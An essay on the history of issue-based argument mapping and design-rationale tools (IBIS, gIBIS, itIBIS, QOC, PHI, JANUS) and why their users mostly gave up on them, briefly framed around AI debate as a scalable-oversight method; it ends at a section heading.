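# Why issue-based argument mapping tools were rarely adopted, and what that means for AI-assisted debate

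## Rittel's method: issues, positions and arguments

An argument map is a diagram or outline that sets out claims as separate items, joined by labelled links such as "supports" and "objects to". Logicians and lawyers drew such maps by hand long before computers. *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970) proposed recording a whole public discussion in this form. Horst Rittel, who taught design at the University of California, Berkeley, and Werner Kunz called their method the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS. Researchers have been building tools based on IBIS or similar methods ever since, but most people who tried them stopped using them.

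Their reasons for giving up matter again because of work on AI safety. Scalable oversight is the search for ways that people or weaker models can supervise more capable AI systems. One such method is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. The judge of a long debate has to keep track of which claim answers which, and the makers of argument maps had been trying to help people do that for decades.

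### Maps before IBIS

In *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, Reed, Walton and Macagno trace the practice to Richard Whately, an English logician and archbishop. A footnote in his 1836 textbook shows a tree with the "Ultimate Conclusion" above the premises that prove it, each with premises of its own. In 1913 the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore went much further with charts for the mass of evidence in a trial. The shape of a node showed the kind of evidence, and the type of arrow showed support or challenge. Buckingham Shum recounts in *The Roots of Computer Supported Argument Visualization* that Wigmore thought a chart could show a lawyer what he actually believed and how he had come to believe it, but not what he ought to believe. Some law schools still teach the charts. Practising lawyers knew of them from Wigmore's famous books on evidence, but Reed and colleagues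 note that the technique never entered the mainstream.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin wanted to describe how people defend claims in ordinary life, which he thought formal logic did badly. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on his model, explain its parts as replies to a challenger. In Toulmin's own example, from 1958, someone makes the claim that Harry is a British subject. When the challenger asks what this is based on, the speaker offers data, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. When the challenger asks how the data support the claim, the speaker states a warrant, a general rule that permits the step, here that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If the challenger doubts the warrant, the speaker cites its backing, which here is the statutes. A qualifier such as "presumably" gives the strength of the claim, and a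 rebuttal names the exceptions, for instance that both of Harry's parents were aliens.

Toulmin's scheme became a standard exercise in American argumentation courses. But Hitchcock and Verheij report that, in the experience of James Klumpp, who works in speech communication, students have great difficulty telling data from warrants when they must write each part as a proposition. The scheme also fits one speaker defending one claim, so a committee considering four proposals would need four diagrams and some way to connect them.

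Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, added the computer, though at first only as an idea. Engelbart (1962) described an imaginary demonstration in which an expert called Joe sits a visitor down at a machine with two screens. The visitor talks, rather aimlessly, until the statements fill five frames, and the two of them tidy the list. Joe then links each statement to its "antecedents", the earlier statements on which it rests, and the computer draws the result as a network of dots and lines. Engelbart wanted this because prose presents statements one after another, while the sixth statement in an argument may rest directly on only the first, fourth and fifth. A reader who wonders "How come?" about a claim should be able to call up its grounds and clear everything else off the screen. The visitor supplies statements and opinions about them, but Joe, a practised operator, does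 much of the structuring by making the links.

### Wicked problems

Rittel's interest in argument grew out of planning. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which began as a conference talk in December 1969, divides problems into tame and wicked ones. Solving an equation and forcing checkmate in five moves are tame problems, because the task is clear and so is whether someone has accomplished it. A wicked problem has no agreed definition, no stopping rule and no objective test of success. Rittel and Webber class nearly all public policy questions as wicked, from the route of a freeway to the rate of a tax.

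Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems. The first, which is the most important to their argument, is that planners cannot define a wicked problem first and solve it afterwards, as systems engineering textbooks prescribed. Poverty, for example, is partly a matter of low income, but the cause may lie in the economy or in workers' skills. If it lies in skills, it may lie in the schools, and then in some particular part of the schools. Each answer redefines the problem and already contains a remedy. Planners can also always do better, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They have no complete list of possible solutions to choose from, and they cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then remove it.

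Evidence does not settle the matter either. If a city hires more police and crime still rises, a defender of the policy can say that crime would have risen faster without them, or that it is too early to tell. Rittel and Webber thought that people mostly pick the explanation that suits their intentions.

Rittel and Webber's remedy was to treat planning as an argumentative process, in which participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution by criticising one another's judgments. Buckingham Shum describes the superiority of this approach as a testable claim, but Rittel and Webber did not test it. They argued from examples, which support their account of planning problems much better than their remedy. One can agree that the siting of a freeway has no stopping rule and still doubt that writing down everybody's arguments will help. McCall and Burge, in *Untangling Wicked Problems*,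 complain that later interpretations of the theory conflict both with each other and with what Rittel and Webber wrote.

### The rules of IBIS

Kunz and Rittel meant IBIS for political decisions. Their abstract, reprinted in CogNexus Institute's *Horst Rittel's Legacy*, lists six kinds of element: topics, issues, questions of fact, positions, arguments and model problems. Government agencies were already trying out three manually operated versions.

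Most later accounts keep only three of the six. An issue is a question that people deliberate about. A position is a proposed answer to it, and rival positions can sit side by side under the same issue. An argument is a statement for or against a position. Buckingham Shum's diagram of the method permits these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Position | responds to | Issue |
| Argument | supports; objects to | Position |
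| Issue | generalises; specialises; replaces; questions; is suggested by | Issue |
| Issue | questions; is suggested by | Position or argument |

Accounts differ on the links between issues. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) lists "similar to", "temporal successor of" and "logical successor of" among the original links.

A discussion opens with an issue, someone responds with a position, and others attach arguments to the position. Any of these items can prompt a new issue. This structure suits wicked problems well. A participant who thinks the group is asking the wrong question can add an issue that questions or replaces the first one, and an issue can have any number of positions, since no list of solutions to a wicked problem is ever complete.

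Other moves are illegal. A position cannot attach to another position, an argument cannot attach directly to an issue, and one argument cannot answer another. The last restriction is awkward because people often answer each other's arguments. A later statement of the method, *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988), lets an argument support or object to another argument.

The method has no rule for ending a discussion. If every item can prompt a new issue, the network can grow for as long as anyone has something to add, and the group stops for the same outside reasons as Rittel and Webber's planner. The method also has no node type for decisions. Fischer and colleagues call the choice of which answers to accept and which to reject "resolution", and a group can tick the winning position, but no link shows which argument was decisive or why it outweighed the others.

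### Five remarks about a file format

Suppose three colleagues have to choose a file format for exporting customer records. Ana says, "Let's just use CSV, everyone can open it." (CSV is plain text with commas between the values.) Ben says, "Until somebody types a comma in the notes field again." Ana says, "That's only quoting, we can fix that." Chloe prefers JSON, a text format that lets one record contain another. She says, "JSON doesn't have that problem, and don't we want nested records anyway?" Ben says, "Depends who's reading them. If it's finance they'll want Excel, so forget JSON."

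The exchange takes perhaps twenty seconds. As an IBIS network it might look like this:

- Issue 1: Which format should the export use?
  - Position (responds to issue 1): CSV.
    - Argument (supports CSV): Everyone can open a CSV file.
    - Argument (objects to CSV): A comma in the notes field breaks the file.
      - Issue 2 (questions this argument): Can the team stop commas from breaking the file?
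        - Position (responds to issue 2): Yes, by putting quotation marks around the text.
  - Position (responds to issue 1): JSON.
    - Argument (supports JSON): Commas in the notes field do no harm.
    - Argument (supports JSON): JSON can hold nested records.
      - Issue 3 (questions this argument): Does the export need nested records?
    - Argument (objects to JSON): Finance staff cannot easily open JSON in Excel.
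      - Issue 4 (is suggested by this argument): Who will read the files?
        - Position (responds to issue 4): The finance staff.

The mapper turned five remarks into thirteen nodes and twelve links, and had to think about each one. Nobody in the room said issue 1 aloud. Ben's first remark was a complaint about an earlier problem, and the mapper had to find the claim in it. Ana's reply to him was an argument against an argument, so under the three-node rules it had to become a new issue with its own position, though under the 1988 rules it could have stayed a single argument. Chloe's question about nested records was partly an argument for JSON and partly a real question, and a different mapper might have recorded only one of these.

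The map omits Ben's condition. He objected to JSON only if finance would be reading the files, so the answer to issue 1 depends on the answer to issue 4. IBIS has no link for that. Raymond McCall, who co-wrote *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, pointed out this gap in the late 1970s and devised a variant, the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI), to close it. In PHI, one issue "serves" another if settling the first influences how people settle the second, and this single relation replaces all of Rittel's links between issues. McCall also included questions that nobody disputes. "Who will read the files?" is probably one of them, since a phone call would answer it, and the choice of format depends on the answer.

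However, the map lets a colleague who joins the project a month later see that nobody answered issue 3, which would be very hard to notice in a recording of the meeting.

### Who writes the map, and who reads it

That late-arriving colleague is the typical reader of a design rationale, a record of why a design is as it is, including the options its designers rejected. Designers write it while they work, or reconstruct it soon afterwards, for people who will alter the design months or years later. Fischer and colleagues warn that without such a record, a newcomer is likely to violate constraints and repeat old errors. Software researchers took up IBIS mainly to record design rationale. They developed programs such as gIBIS, which displayed the network on a screen, and related notations such as Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC), for comparing design options.

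Argument mapping, in the narrower sense used in logic textbooks, usually starts from an argument already in writing. A student or analyst breaks the text into parts to judge it, and is often the map's only reader apart from a teacher. In online deliberation, the participants write the map themselves, from different places and at different times, and read one another's entries while the question is still open. Buckingham Shum identifies early relatives of such systems in the computer conferences that Murray Turoff and his colleagues ran in the 1970s, where contributions had predefined types and members could vote to expose disagreement.

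The difference matters for judging success because a student benefits from a map while drawing it, whereas a designer who records a rationale does the work for a later reader, who may never read it.

### What counts as adoption

A tool counts as adopted when people other than its makers keep using it by choice. Tool-builders have tended to apply weaker tests. McCall's team in Heidelberg wrote MIKROPLIS, a program for PHI, and used it to record its own design, which shows little more than that the software worked. In 1984 they hired an American physician to try it full-time for three months. In eleven weeks he built a network on health care policy equivalent to 500 single-spaced pages, and he felt that no other method would have let him do it. This is good evidence that an outsider can use such a tool productively, but the team paid him to use it, and the network was the product he had to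 deliver. Fischer and colleagues concede that many people who wanted to design something else found that the effort outweighed the immediate benefit.

By this standard, IBIS was not adopted in its first decade. Fischer and colleagues report that between 1970 and 1980 it was tried in projects for the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities, the West German parliament and the German federal offices for the environment and for health. Although the projects were generally well funded, none of the systems got past the pilot stage, and each was judged to have somehow failed to serve the task. Fischer and colleagues were promoting McCall's variant as the remedy, so their diagnosis of IBIS deserves some caution, but chance is unlikely to explain why all five pilots failed.

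The pilots don't show whether the fault lay in the method or in the clerical work of running it. McCall's team had reason to suspect both. In 1979 they began using PHI, the repaired version of the method, on typewriters and word processors. Within a year the bookkeeping had become so laborious and error-prone that they started writing software.

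## gIBIS and the first trials at work, 1987–1991

If the IBIS pilots of the 1970s failed because of clerical work, better software should have made the method succeed. Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman wrote such software at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, funded by American computer companies. Dutoit, McCall and colleagues (2006), in *Rationale Management in Software Engineering*, recount that Conklin came across Rittel's writings on wicked problems in the mid-1980s and thought they explained why software design had proved so hard. He contacted Rittel, who told him about IBIS. Conklin and Begeman (1988) described the resulting program in *gIBIS*.

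gIBIS was a hypertext system, which stored text in small pieces joined by links that a reader could follow. In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003) recall that researchers at the time expected designers to enter their own issues and arguments during design sessions, because the software would make this easy. The researchers expected software engineers to go first, since they were presumably disciplined and motivated, and people in fields such as law and policy to follow.

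### What a user of gIBIS saw

gIBIS is short for "graphical IBIS". Without a computer, a design team that wanted to see a large IBIS network had to draw it on paper, where crossing lines and erasures soon made it unreadable, or pin it up around a room with paper and string. *Presentation of Rationale*, a 2008 textbook chapter, explains that a wall is big enough and easy to rearrange, but a team can't save the layout for the next project or share it with a colleague in another city.

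gIBIS put the wall on a workstation screen. Every node had a type (issue, position or argument), and labelled links joined the nodes. To add something, a user selected a node and chose from a menu of the moves that IBIS allows from there. From an issue, for example, the user could respond with a position, but the menu did not offer an argument attached directly to the issue, because the rules forbid it. Colour helped users find their way around the network. A shared database held everything, so that people at different machines on the office network could work on the same map.

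With the menus, users didn't have to memorise the rules, but they got much less help with deciding what type of remark they were adding. Chloe's remark about nested records, for example, could have gone into the file-format map as an argument or as an issue. Both moves are legal from the JSON position, so a menu of legal moves would have offered both, and the user would still have had to choose.

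### A year at MCC

Over about a year, 32 people at MCC used the tool. They built 33 issue groups, each a separate network on its own subject, with 2,091 nodes and 2,214 links in all.

The two thousand nodes come to about 65 per person, or slightly more than one a week. The file-format conversation produced thirteen nodes in twenty seconds. At that rate, the MCC database would correspond to less than an hour of talk. The comparison is rough because people probably condense a good deal of discussion into each entry they type, and Dutoit and colleagues note that a single IBIS argument can run to several paragraphs. Some of the 32 people may also have used the tool only briefly. Even so, gIBIS can have held only a small part of what they discussed in a year. The groups were also small, averaging 63 nodes, while Rittel's own projects typically dealt with 30 to 50 issues, not counting positions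 and arguments.

A connected group needs at least one link fewer than it has nodes, so 33 connected groups with 2,091 nodes in total need at least 2,058 links. The users drew only 156 more. If each group was connected, the maps were nearly trees, with few links between branches. Fischer and colleagues describe the networks of Rittel's IBIS as dense and tangled. gIBIS had the colour display and the database to handle such networks, but its users mostly drew maps that would have fitted into an indented outline.

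Conklin and Begeman also found that 31% of the issues had no position and 59% of the positions had no argument. An issue without a position may be a useful reminder of an open question, and a position without an argument may be one that nobody disputed, so these gaps don't necessarily mean that the users were careless or had lost interest. In the file-format map, which is an invented example, one of the four issues has no position and two of the four positions have no argument, although the map faithfully records an ordinary discussion. The example is far too small to prove anything about MCC, but it shows that gaps of roughly this size can appear in a faithful record.

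Whatever caused them, the gaps matter because one of the tool's main purposes was to show why the group had favoured an answer. For most positions, a later reader of the database would have found no reason recorded.

Many of the maps had one main author, who wrote most of the nodes. Conklin and Begeman described gIBIS in their paper's subtitle as a tool for "exploratory policy discussion", but such a map is closer to a set of private notes. Taking notes is a good use of the tool, and it benefits the writer immediately. However, we learn less from the trial about groups arguing through a map than we might expect from its 32 users.

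These users were also researchers trying out a tool their colleagues had built, so they had help nearby and some professional curiosity about hypertext. An engineer with a deadline would have had neither, so these researchers probably wrote more than a commercial team would have written unprompted. The gaps are harder to interpret, because people trying out a tool leave things half finished. Conklin and Begeman had no comparison group working without gIBIS, so the counts can't show whether the tool improved anyone's decisions.

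### Benefits and complaints

Some early users found that having to sort their thoughts into issues, positions and arguments focused their thinking about a design. The map also made gaps easier to see, because an issue with nothing beneath it stands out more on a screen than an unanswered question does in a page of notes. Other users found the notation an awkward distraction from the design. *Presentation of Rationale* traces this split through nearly forty years of experience with IBIS and its descendants.

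Conklin and Begeman acknowledged several faults in gIBIS, including that it made people divide up their ideas too early. A designer with half an idea had to decide whether it was an issue or a position, name it and link it to something before knowing quite what it was. Conklin and colleagues add that users of such systems found the resulting structures hard to change, so a bad early division took a lot of work to undo.

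Readers also lost track of the argument, because they saw separate items on a screen and didn't know, as the writer did, how one led to the next. The tool was in the tradition of Engelbart, who had wanted to free arguments from the single order that prose imposes. But that order tells readers where to begin and what to read next, so a writer who gives it up has to guide them some other way.

IBIS also had no place for goals. In the file-format conversation, "finance must be able to open the file" is a requirement for every format. The map only implies it, through "Everyone can open a CSV file" under one position and "Finance staff cannot easily open JSON in Excel" under the other, with no link between the two. Dutoit and colleagues point out that a team needs the criteria stated separately to check a finished design against its requirements, and IBIS leaves them implicit in the arguments.

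The lack of a node for decisions caused a more practical problem. gIBIS users had to keep track elsewhere of their decisions and the code or other results that followed. Conklin and Begeman considered highlighting the winning position on the screen, but this would have left out the reasons for preferring it to its rivals. They also discussed adding a second layer of argument about the nodes themselves, where people could debate the choice between positions. This would have solved the problem but made an already demanding notation much more complicated.

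A later project suggests that a record should include decisions above all. *Presentation of Rationale* describes Raison d'Etre, a project in which researchers interviewed a dozen members of a software product team repeatedly over twelve months and stored about a thousand short video clips. The team members only partly agreed on why they had made their decisions, and didn't even fully agree on which decisions they had made.

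Finally, users disputed how to classify remarks. On a shared map, two people can both understand Chloe's remark and still disagree about whether it is an issue or an argument, and settling that doesn't help them choose a format. Classification hardly matters in private notes, because the writer can pick a type and move on.

Conklin and Begeman concluded that the IBIS method was still incomplete but that the tool suited it well. That seems right, and it helps separate the two possible causes left over from the 1970s. Most of these complaints concern what IBIS requires people to write, and a faster program would not have removed them. Fischer and colleagues found much the same with their own software, MIKROPLIS, which greatly reduced errors and secretarial work but left a large amount of conceptual and editorial work.

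### The trial at NCR

In the next trial, a team at NCR, a manufacturer of cash registers and computers, used IBIS on a real development project. Yakemovic and Conklin (1990) first described the trial in *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System*, and Conklin and Yakemovic (1991) discussed it again in *A Process-Oriented Approach to Design Rationale*.

The NCR team used itIBIS, a version of the method in plain indented text that looks much like the file-format map in the previous section. Because the MCC maps were close to trees, a team that wrote outlines probably lost little by giving up the graphics. It also needed no special display and could keep its IBIS record as the minutes of its meetings.

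"Process-oriented" in the 1991 title means that the team recorded issues as they came up, in roughly the form in which people discussed them. The inventors of QOC, a notation for comparing design options, preferred to wait and then construct a tidy justification of the finished design. They objected that recording issues in IBIS as they come up yields only a history of the discussion. Dutoit and colleagues reply that people have often used IBIS to justify finished designs too, so the objection is to a working practice and not to the notation. Recording issues as they come up is attractive to a busy team because somebody has to take minutes anyway, and the only extra work is structuring them.

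Researchers generally count the NCR trial as a success. It is better evidence than the MCC figures because the team, unlike McCall's physician, kept the record only to help deliver another product. But Conklin had invented gIBIS and helped to write both reports, and a single team can't show how much depended on the people in it. Conklin and colleagues later called the case study a "limited success", and Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, including Conklin, repeated the phrase in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (2005). They still took it as a sign that the difficulties seen with the early tools could be overcome, and it encouraged Conklin to launch a commercial program, QuestMap.

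### Why other teams did not follow

Other groups declined to adopt the method and did not want to read what it produced. They would use the minutes only in ordinary prose.

Nobody could blame this failure on an expensive workstation or a slow database, because this version was plain text. The other groups also had a working example on a real project, which most potential users of IBIS never get. They were declining the notation and the habits that went with it.

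It also runs against one of the field's main hopes. Buckingham Shum and colleagues recall that the early researchers expected networks of icons to be intuitive enough that very different people could join an analysis without learning a cryptic formal scheme. IBIS has about as few types as such a scheme could have, yet the neighbouring groups still wanted paragraphs. Conklin and colleagues later compared learning to think in hypertext with becoming fluent in a new language. On that view, the NCR team had learned a language that the neighbouring groups did not read.

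Rewriting the minutes also added work. Structured minutes take little extra effort if they replace ordinary minutes, but not if somebody has to write a prose version as well. Buckingham Shum and colleagues define the capture problem as the difficulty of getting good reasoning into a record without disrupting the work or employing dedicated scribes. The NCR team had found a way to record its reasoning with fairly little effort, but then needed something like a scribe to turn the record into prose. A development team depends constantly on people outside it, so this work would recur for as long as those people preferred prose.

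Dutoit and colleagues cite Conklin and Yakemovic for another explanation, that successes with design rationale often depend on special circumstances, such as a "champion" who promotes the practice within the project. They add that most projects can't expect to have one. This would explain why one NCR team kept up the practice and the next didn't, since a team without a champion sees only extra work. But the explanation is easy to give in hindsight. Almost any new practice that works somewhere has an enthusiast behind it, and many of these practices go on to spread. The explanation also leaves open why structured minutes still needed a champion after people had seen them work. The demand for prose seems a more specific answer.

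According to Dutoit and colleagues, designers recorded so little rationale anywhere that researchers had few chances to study whether people in real projects could find and use it afterwards. The promised benefit to a colleague who arrives a month later, or to an engineer who changes the design years later, therefore remained mostly untested.

### When the drawing starts

Raymond McCall's trials at the University of Colorado suggest a limit that may have been harder to see in the software projects. In 1985 he taught two design studios of about twenty students each. Both classes had to design a neighbourhood shopping centre in Boulder and record their reasons in PHI, McCall's variant of IBIS. This went well until the students began to draw the buildings. Fischer and colleagues report that from then on it was "effectively impossible" to get them to document anything.

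McCall wondered whether his own teaching or the assignment was to blame, so he had two other students document a housing studio under a nationally known architect, without telling them what he suspected. They filled 175 pages with the reasoning of a group of five, but their record stopped too, shortly after the group began to work out the form of the buildings. The designers had become unable or unwilling to talk to the two students. This second result matters because the designers stopped supplying reasons even though someone else was writing them down.

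These were students, and architects draw far more than programmers do. A software team does much of its early work by talking about requirements, and issues and positions fit that kind of work best. The NCR result may therefore not carry over even to other stages of a software project. But McCall's finding is more credible because he had good reason to hope for a different outcome.

He then videotaped students thinking aloud as they designed a store, a house and a kitchen, over periods of three to ten weeks. For the house, he compared representative stretches of the transcript with the structures of PHI, sentence by sentence and drawing by drawing. PHI handled some things badly, including criteria and hypothetical reasoning, but overall the match was clear. The students reasoned in a form that PHI could represent, but they did not write their reasoning down in that form while they were drawing.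 Fischer and colleagues responded by building the issues and arguments into the software that designers used for drawing.

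## What designers found hard: studies of 1989–1997

The node counts from MCC show how little people recorded, but not what made recording hard. To find out, several researchers around 1990 taught designers a notation, gave them a problem, and then taped or questioned them. Most of the researchers chose QOC, which Allan MacLean, Victoria Bellotti and their colleagues had been developing since 1988.

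### The file format again, in QOC

A QOC diagram contains Questions, which raise design issues; Options, which are possible answers; and Criteria, which are the grounds for choosing between Options. A solid line from an Option to a Criterion means that the Option does well on that Criterion, and a dotted line means that it does badly.

For the choice of file format, the diagram would have one Question on the left, "Which format should the export use?", with lines to two Options, CSV and JSON. Three Criteria would be on the right: finance staff can open the file, commas in the data cause no problems, and the file can hold nested records. A solid line would join CSV to the first Criterion, and dotted lines would join it to the other two. JSON would have a dotted line to the first Criterion and solid lines to the other two.

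This diagram has six items, while the IBIS map had thirteen. "Finance staff can open the file" now appears once, as a test of both formats, which IBIS could not show. But whoever draws the diagram must first decide whether Ana was right that quotation marks solve the comma problem, because if she was, one of the dotted lines should be solid. The diagram also leaves out Chloe's uncertainty about whether the export needs nested records.

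MacLean and his colleagues accepted losses of this kind. According to AcaWiki's summary of their 1991 paper, *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, they meant a QOC diagram to keep only the most important elements of an IBIS history. They also expected QOC to be easy to adopt. The project's own description, Naver Labs Europe's *Design Space Analysis*, calls the basic structure "very simple" and says it should fit into existing practice fairly easily.

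### Four tasks in one sentence

Buckingham Shum, MacLean and colleagues (1997) tested this in *Graphical Argumentation and Design Cognition*, which reports three video studies. In Study A, twelve pairs of software designers, some professionals and some students, had about an hour's training in QOC. Each pair then designed a cash machine and wrote out its reasons on paper in that notation.

The tapes showed the designers handling four tasks at once, which Buckingham Shum and colleagues later named unbundling, classification, naming and structuring. As an invented example, suppose one designer in a pair says, "Let's just have buttons for the usual amounts, that'd get the queue moving." The partner could understand and answer this at once. To put it in a QOC diagram, the pair has to do the following.

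**Unbundling.** The sentence contains a proposal and a reason for it. It also implies a question that neither designer has asked (how should customers choose an amount?) and an alternative that neither has mentioned (letting customers type it). The designers have to separate these four parts before writing anything.

**Classification.** The buttons are an Option. "Get the queue moving" looks like a Criterion but could also be a Question, "How can the machine shorten queues?", with the buttons as one of several answers. Both readings are reasonable, and they lead to different diagrams.

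If the reason is a Criterion, it needs a short label. "Speed" might mean the speed of the machine or of the customer. "Short queues" is closer to what the speaker said, but queue length depends on how many machines the bank installs as well as on the buttons. The label also has to work for Options that nobody has thought of yet.

In **structuring**, or linking, the pair draws a solid line from the buttons to the Criterion. They must then decide what line the keypad should have, and whether the whole cluster belongs under an earlier Question about the screen.

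The pair has to do these tasks while designing a cash machine, and the tasks also interfere with one another. For example, if the pair renames "speed" as "few key presses", the lines already on the paper may be wrong.

Researchers call this extra mental work cognitive overhead. Buckingham Shum and colleagues argue that it is to be expected, because users come to understand a subject better by working out its important distinctions. This is a fair defence of unbundling, which might well lead the pair to notice the keypad. It is a weaker defence of classification, because deciding whether "get the queue moving" is a Criterion or a Question teaches the pair something about QOC but little about cash machines.

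Twelve pairs is a respectable number for a study that analyses video in detail, and *Analysing the Usability of a Design Rationale Notation* (Buckingham Shum, 1995) describes the evidence on these tasks as substantial and consistent. But all of it comes from beginners using paper. A good program would have made structuring less laborious by letting them move items without redrawing them, but they would still have had to classify the items themselves. Practice would probably have helped more, particularly with classification, but Study A can't show how much.

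### Fifteen minutes on a gas jet

A smaller trial gives some idea of the effort required of working designers. In *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, Sutcliffe and Ryan describe a seminar for about twelve software designers from one company. A trainer explained QOC in twenty minutes. The group then had fifteen minutes to outline a safety device for a gas jet, with one member writing on a whiteboard while the others called out ideas.

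The designers spent 31% of their talk on the notation itself, 29% on requirements such as cost and safety, and 24% on alternative designs. They argued, for instance, over whether "handling power failure" was an Option or a Criterion. It can be both, since surviving a power cut is a test for every design and also a feature that somebody has to design. One designer wanted to point out that if the software took a year to write, it might not be worth doing for a contract of that size. The group couldn't see how to express this in the notation and settled for low product cost and low development cost as Criteria. As with Ben's objection to JSON in the IBIS map, the speaker stated a condition but only a preference was written down.

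Six of the designers filled in an anonymous questionnaire afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated QOC 5 on average for ease of learning and 3 for usefulness in their field. They gave an average of 2.2 when asked whether the diagram they had just drawn included the relevant Options and Criteria. So they thought the notation was manageable but had produced a poor account of the problem.

Sutcliffe and Ryan attributed the 31% mainly to novelty, which seems right for people who had known the method for twenty minutes. Their follow-up eight months later is harder to discount. None of the seven designers who replied had used QOC again, and none expected to. Five said they had had no opportunity, and two said it was inappropriate. No manager had pushed them to use it, which makes the result less damning. But six of the seven were using another design method or notation, so they had no general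 objection to drawing diagrams. They said they mostly added features to existing packages, where they reused old designs and seldom had a new one to argue about.

### Vague problems and settled ones

That last explanation is consistent with the main result of the 1997 paper, that QOC helped designers most while a problem was still vague and distracted them once it was well defined.

Study B followed one designer through three sessions over three and a half months. Buckingham Shum concluded from it that laying out separate, competing Options is the wrong model for what he called "evolutionary" work, in which a designer goes deeper into a single complex idea. The designer changes one detail, sees what follows, and then adjusts another. The only alternative to the current idea is a slightly older version of it, so the designer would have to invent competitors to have something to compare in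 the diagram.

In Study C, two software teams each worked on a set problem and on a problem of their own. One team, called NetGroup in the paper, was still working out what its problem was, and the notation helped. The other, FileGroup, was using QOC to write down decisions it had already made, and its members gained little from it as designers. With only one team on each side, the contrast may partly reflect the people involved. It is more convincing because MacLean and Bellotti, who had helped create QOC, co-wrote the paper and had no obvious reason to look for a limit to its usefulness.

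McCall's architecture students, who used a different notation called PHI, showed the same pattern. They recorded their reasons until they began to draw buildings, which is evolutionary work in the same sense. Rittel had intended IBIS for wicked problems, so he might have taken these findings as support for his theory, but they were bad news for people who wanted a design rationale. If designers record their reasons only while doing so helps them, the record will be full of early doubts and contain very little about the later, detailed choices that a maintenance engineer is likely to ask about.

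### Two weeks on a tourist map

*Perceptions of Design Rationale* (Jørgensen and Aboulafia, 1995) complicates the result. Its 23 participants, graduate students in Copenhagen, had much more time than anyone at the gas-jet seminar. After three weeks of classes and exercises, they spent two weeks designing a tourist information system whose screens were too small to show the whole city map. The seven groups worked an average of 104 hours each. The largest set of diagrams had 17 Questions, 41 Options and 46 Criteria.

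The students liked QOC more than the professionals had. Of the six groups that commented on its use for organising material, five were positive, and even a group that had struggled badly praised it as documentation. One group pointed out that ordinary documentation usually describes the good side of the chosen solution, whereas QOC compares all the solutions. The students were reporting to the teacher who had taught them the method, though Jørgensen and Aboulafia had asked them to be frank and some of the criticism was strong. Most students also found QOC harder than they had expected. After the assignment, 60% raised their estimate of how long it would take to master, and only 10% lowered it.

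Three of the seven groups ran into severe trouble early and never returned to using QOC constructively. Groups that began by analysing the three screen designs suggested in the assignment found the notation easier to use. Others began, sensibly, with a thorough study of tourists, maps and map-reading, and found so many possibilities that they couldn't fit them into Questions, Options and Criteria. The groups that explored the problem most broadly therefore had the most difficulty, contrary to what the 1997 result would suggest. Sutcliffe and Ryan also suspected that QOC might not cope with large, open-ended problems at the requirements stage, although a fifteen-minute whiteboard session is weak evidence for that.

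The two findings may be compatible, because a problem can be vague in different ways. A team may have several rival designs and no agreed way of choosing between them, or it may not have any designs yet. QOC can help the first team, but the second has nothing to put in the diagram. Several of the Copenhagen groups said, in effect, that the diagrams were good for arranging existing ideas and bad for producing new ones. If so, the notation is useful for a fairly short part of a project, after the team has its first ideas and before it chooses one. Seven student groups aren't enough to establish this, and the ones that started from the given designs may simply have been more careful.

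### The student who did not recognise his own reasoning

Fischer and colleagues report that the student whose talk clearly matched PHI in McCall's videotapes had said, before he saw the analysis, that he could not think in PHI form while designing. When McCall showed him the tapes, he was very surprised and agreed that he had been thinking that way.

Fischer and colleagues explained this with Donald Schön's theory, which separates skilled action from reflection on it. A designer who is drawing well doesn't attend to each step, and stops to reflect only when something goes wrong. Fischer and colleagues compare the student to a pianist, who can't play while watching their own fingers. On this view, a notation can describe a designer's reasoning accurately and still be unusable during design, because using it means attending to the reasoning.

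The theory fits the case, but only one student was studied, and the man who analysed the tapes had invented the notation. Almost any talk about what to do next contains questions, possible answers and reasons, so it easily fits PHI. A simpler problem may have mattered just as much, which is that designers constantly refer to parts of the drawing in front of them. A proposal like "Move it nearer that wall" is complete at the drawing board but meaningless in a separate file of issues.

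PHI also failed to keep designers on the questions that mattered. It arranged all issues under one root issue for the whole project, such as "What should be the design of this kitchen?" Designers still spent time on issues that had little effect on the result, a habit architects call "talkitecture".

The team responded to the puzzle by building JANUS, a program for designing kitchens. The user placed a sink, a stove and a refrigerator on a floor plan. If the total distance between the three was more than about 23 feet, a message appeared, and clicking on it opened the arguments for and against that limit. The user therefore saw an argument only when it concerned something they had just done.

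In informal tests, novices learned useful rules this way, and every user said the messages were helpful reminders, but many ignored them while placing things. One woman explained that she could attend to only one thing at a time and would rather finish a part of the design and then ask for criticism. Another user disagreed with some of the arguments and wanted to add his own, which the program did not allow. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, using kitchen design books and tapes of designers at work. JANUS made arguments easier to read at the right moment, but it did not solve the capture problem, because designers did not have to write the arguments themselves.

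### The survey of 1994

By then researchers had been building such systems for more than a decade. *Argumentation-Based Design Rationale: What Use at What Cost?* (Buckingham Shum and Hammond, 1994) surveyed the literature to establish what this work had shown. According to Jørgensen and Aboulafia, the survey found little empirical evidence, apart from anecdotes, for the claims people made about design rationale. Looking back in 2005, Buckingham Shum and colleagues called the evidence on usability and usefulness weak, given how much system-building had been done.

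This verdict counts against the enthusiasts, but it does not show that the notations were useless. Karsenty was one of the few researchers to test whether a later designer would benefit from the record. In his 1996 study, which Sutcliffe and Ryan describe, he gave designers the recorded rationale for a solution to a mechanical engineering problem and noted what they asked as they tried to reuse the solution. The documents answered 41% of their questions, including some about why the original designers had made their choices. The rest were often about how the solution worked, which a record of reasons would not normally cover.

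## Why users gave up: the explanations compared

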